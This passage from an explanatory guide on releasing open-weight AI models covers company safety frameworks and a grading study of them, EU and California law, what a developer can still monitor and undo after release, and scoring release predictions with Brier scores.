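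Some companies base security on the same kind of comparison. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy that METR hosts, requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. Exempting weaker models is reasonable because a thief could download something better. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, so DeepSeek's separate comparison in each risk area is safer.

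In the most detailed independent grading of such policies, every company scored poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 51%.

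| Part of the policy | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other responses | 21% | 54% |
| Finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risk and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

A developer can use these scores to decide what to improve first. It could greatly improve its decision-making and checks by copying practices that other companies already use. Copying would help much less with measuring risk, where even the best practices combined score only 28%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say.

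The grades measure written promises, so a careless company with a long policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. The researchers also worked for SaferAI, which advocates stronger risk management, and some of the researchers had helped to write the framework they used to grade companies. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check any they doubt. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their policies without a clear explanation. A developer can avoid suspicion of doing this by keeping old versions of its policy online and explaining each change.

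### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most open models more leniently than closed ones. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic information about its design and use, does not have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence has the latter requirement, so it probably would not qualify.

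The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The loan of 1,000 chips for a year in the earlier example would be enough to exceed that. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. They can use the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

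The Act has less effect on people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. Other laws may still punish what they do with the model, but the original developer should not expect the AI Act's testing rules to apply to most altered copies.

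California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about eight times the computing in that loan. Developers that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law does not prohibit open weights or set a limit on risk.

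SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for not following their own frameworks gives them an incentive to write vague promises, because a company that promises to withhold a model above a stated score is easier to fine than one that promises to "consider" withholding it. The fine is also small compared with the revenue of the companies the law covers.

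The US federal government has encouraged open weights rather than restricting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, and the two Republican committee chairs who investigated Chinese models in 2026 also favoured American open weights. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a developer covered by SB 53 must comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

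A developer can therefore comply with all of these rules and still make a bad release. The European rules come closest to requiring an assessment of the decision itself, but they largely let the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What a developer can see and undo after release

Once weights are public, a developer can't see what people do with private copies and depends on what others choose to publish or report. It can count downloads, look for altered versions on sites such as Hugging Face, read research about the model and ask hosting companies for usage totals. DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research and to accept complaints through published contact points. Tse and colleagues write that a host can attach hidden marks to AI-generated text or images, but someone running the weights can turn the marking off. Without the marks, it is harder to trace a fake video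 or a phishing campaign to the model.

The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that an open model is safe. If investigators discover only 5% of serious incidents and trace them to the model, a year without a known incident is compatible with as many as 60 actual ones, at 95% confidence. If a hosted service detects 90% of incidents, the same record is compatible with about three. The developer of an open model should estimate what share of incidents it would detect before treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

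A developer can also respond in more ways if it hosts the model.

| What the developer discovers | If it hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| People have found a way around the safeguards | Install a fix for every user | Publish a corrected version, which people may not adopt |
| A criminal group is using the model | Close its accounts, keep the records and inform the police | Pass on whatever public evidence it finds |
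| Retraining makes the model much more dangerous than expected | Stop offering fine-tuning | Warn likely victims, pay for defences and delay the next release |
| Customers rely on the model for work it does badly | Restrict that use or contact the customers | Issue a public warning |

Hosting a model doesn't make everything reversible, and the host needs to act within hours to get the full benefit of controlling it. The host should therefore decide before launch who can switch the model off at night or on a weekend. That person should not need a committee's approval, because a few hours offline usually does less harm than a continuing attack.

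The developer of an open model has to prepare different responses. Before publication, it can agree on a contact at each major host and model-sharing site, get contact details for the public agencies it would warn, and set aside money for defensive work. What it learns after publication will be most useful for decisions about later models. For example, if an outside laboratory retrains the model and pushes it past the agreed danger limit, the developer should raise its estimate of the danger for its next model and find out what its own test missed.

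### Recording predictions and scoring them

A board that reviews a release a year later will find it hard to remember what it expected, because people who know the outcome tend to think they saw it coming. The developer can prevent this by writing down predictions before it approves the release, giving each a probability, a deadline and a named person who will decide whether it came true. It can leave a dated copy with an outsider so that nobody can edit the predictions later.

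The developer can then score the predictions. A common method is the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. For each prediction, the developer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so exaggerating doesn't help.

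The following invented example concerns a developer that published weights to help 100 small organisations become more independent.

| Prediction | Release team | Safety team | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a copy without refusals within 30 days | 95% | 99% | Yes |
| A rival publishes an equally capable model within six months | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| At least 30 of the 100 organisations run the weights within a year | 70% | 40% | No |
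| An outside tester retrains the model past the danger limit within a year | 5% | 25% | No |
| A government links a serious attack to the model within a year | 2% | 10% | No |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.10 | |

The scores are too close, and the predictions too few, to show which team forecasts better. The board can learn more from the individual errors. Nearly all of the release team's score comes from being too confident that the organisations would run the weights, so the board should be sceptical the next time that team predicts wide adoption. The safety team's largest error was expecting a rival to catch up later than it did, which suggests that the team also overestimated how long withholding the model would have protected people.

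The developer should also make predictions about models it withholds. If it keeps a model closed because it expects a five-month lead over rivals and thinks defenders will use that time to patch most vulnerable machines, it can later check both predictions. Otherwise it will examine the harm from models it released but never notice the benefits it lost by withholding others, and its reviews will gradually make it too cautious.

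Scoring works badly for the prediction that matters most, the chance of severe effects. In the earlier example, a developer maximising expected value should publish the model if that chance is 5% and host it if the chance is 10%. To rule out a 10% chance with 95% confidence, the developer would need 29 comparable releases in a row without a severe effect. At four releases a year, that would take more than seven years, and the models would change so much that the early results would be little use for judging later releases. The developer should therefore also predict events that would come before a severe effect and happen more often, such as an outside test result above the danger limit or a failed attack that used the model.

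A very bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong. If a developer publishes 20 models and each has a 5% chance of severe effects, it should expect about one to go badly even if every estimate was correct. A reckless release can also turn out well. The reviewers should ask whether the estimates were reasonable given what people knew, whether anyone ignored a warning, and whether the company kept to the limit it had set. If it repeatedly published models that exceeded that limit, the board should tighten the approval process even if none has caused harm yet.
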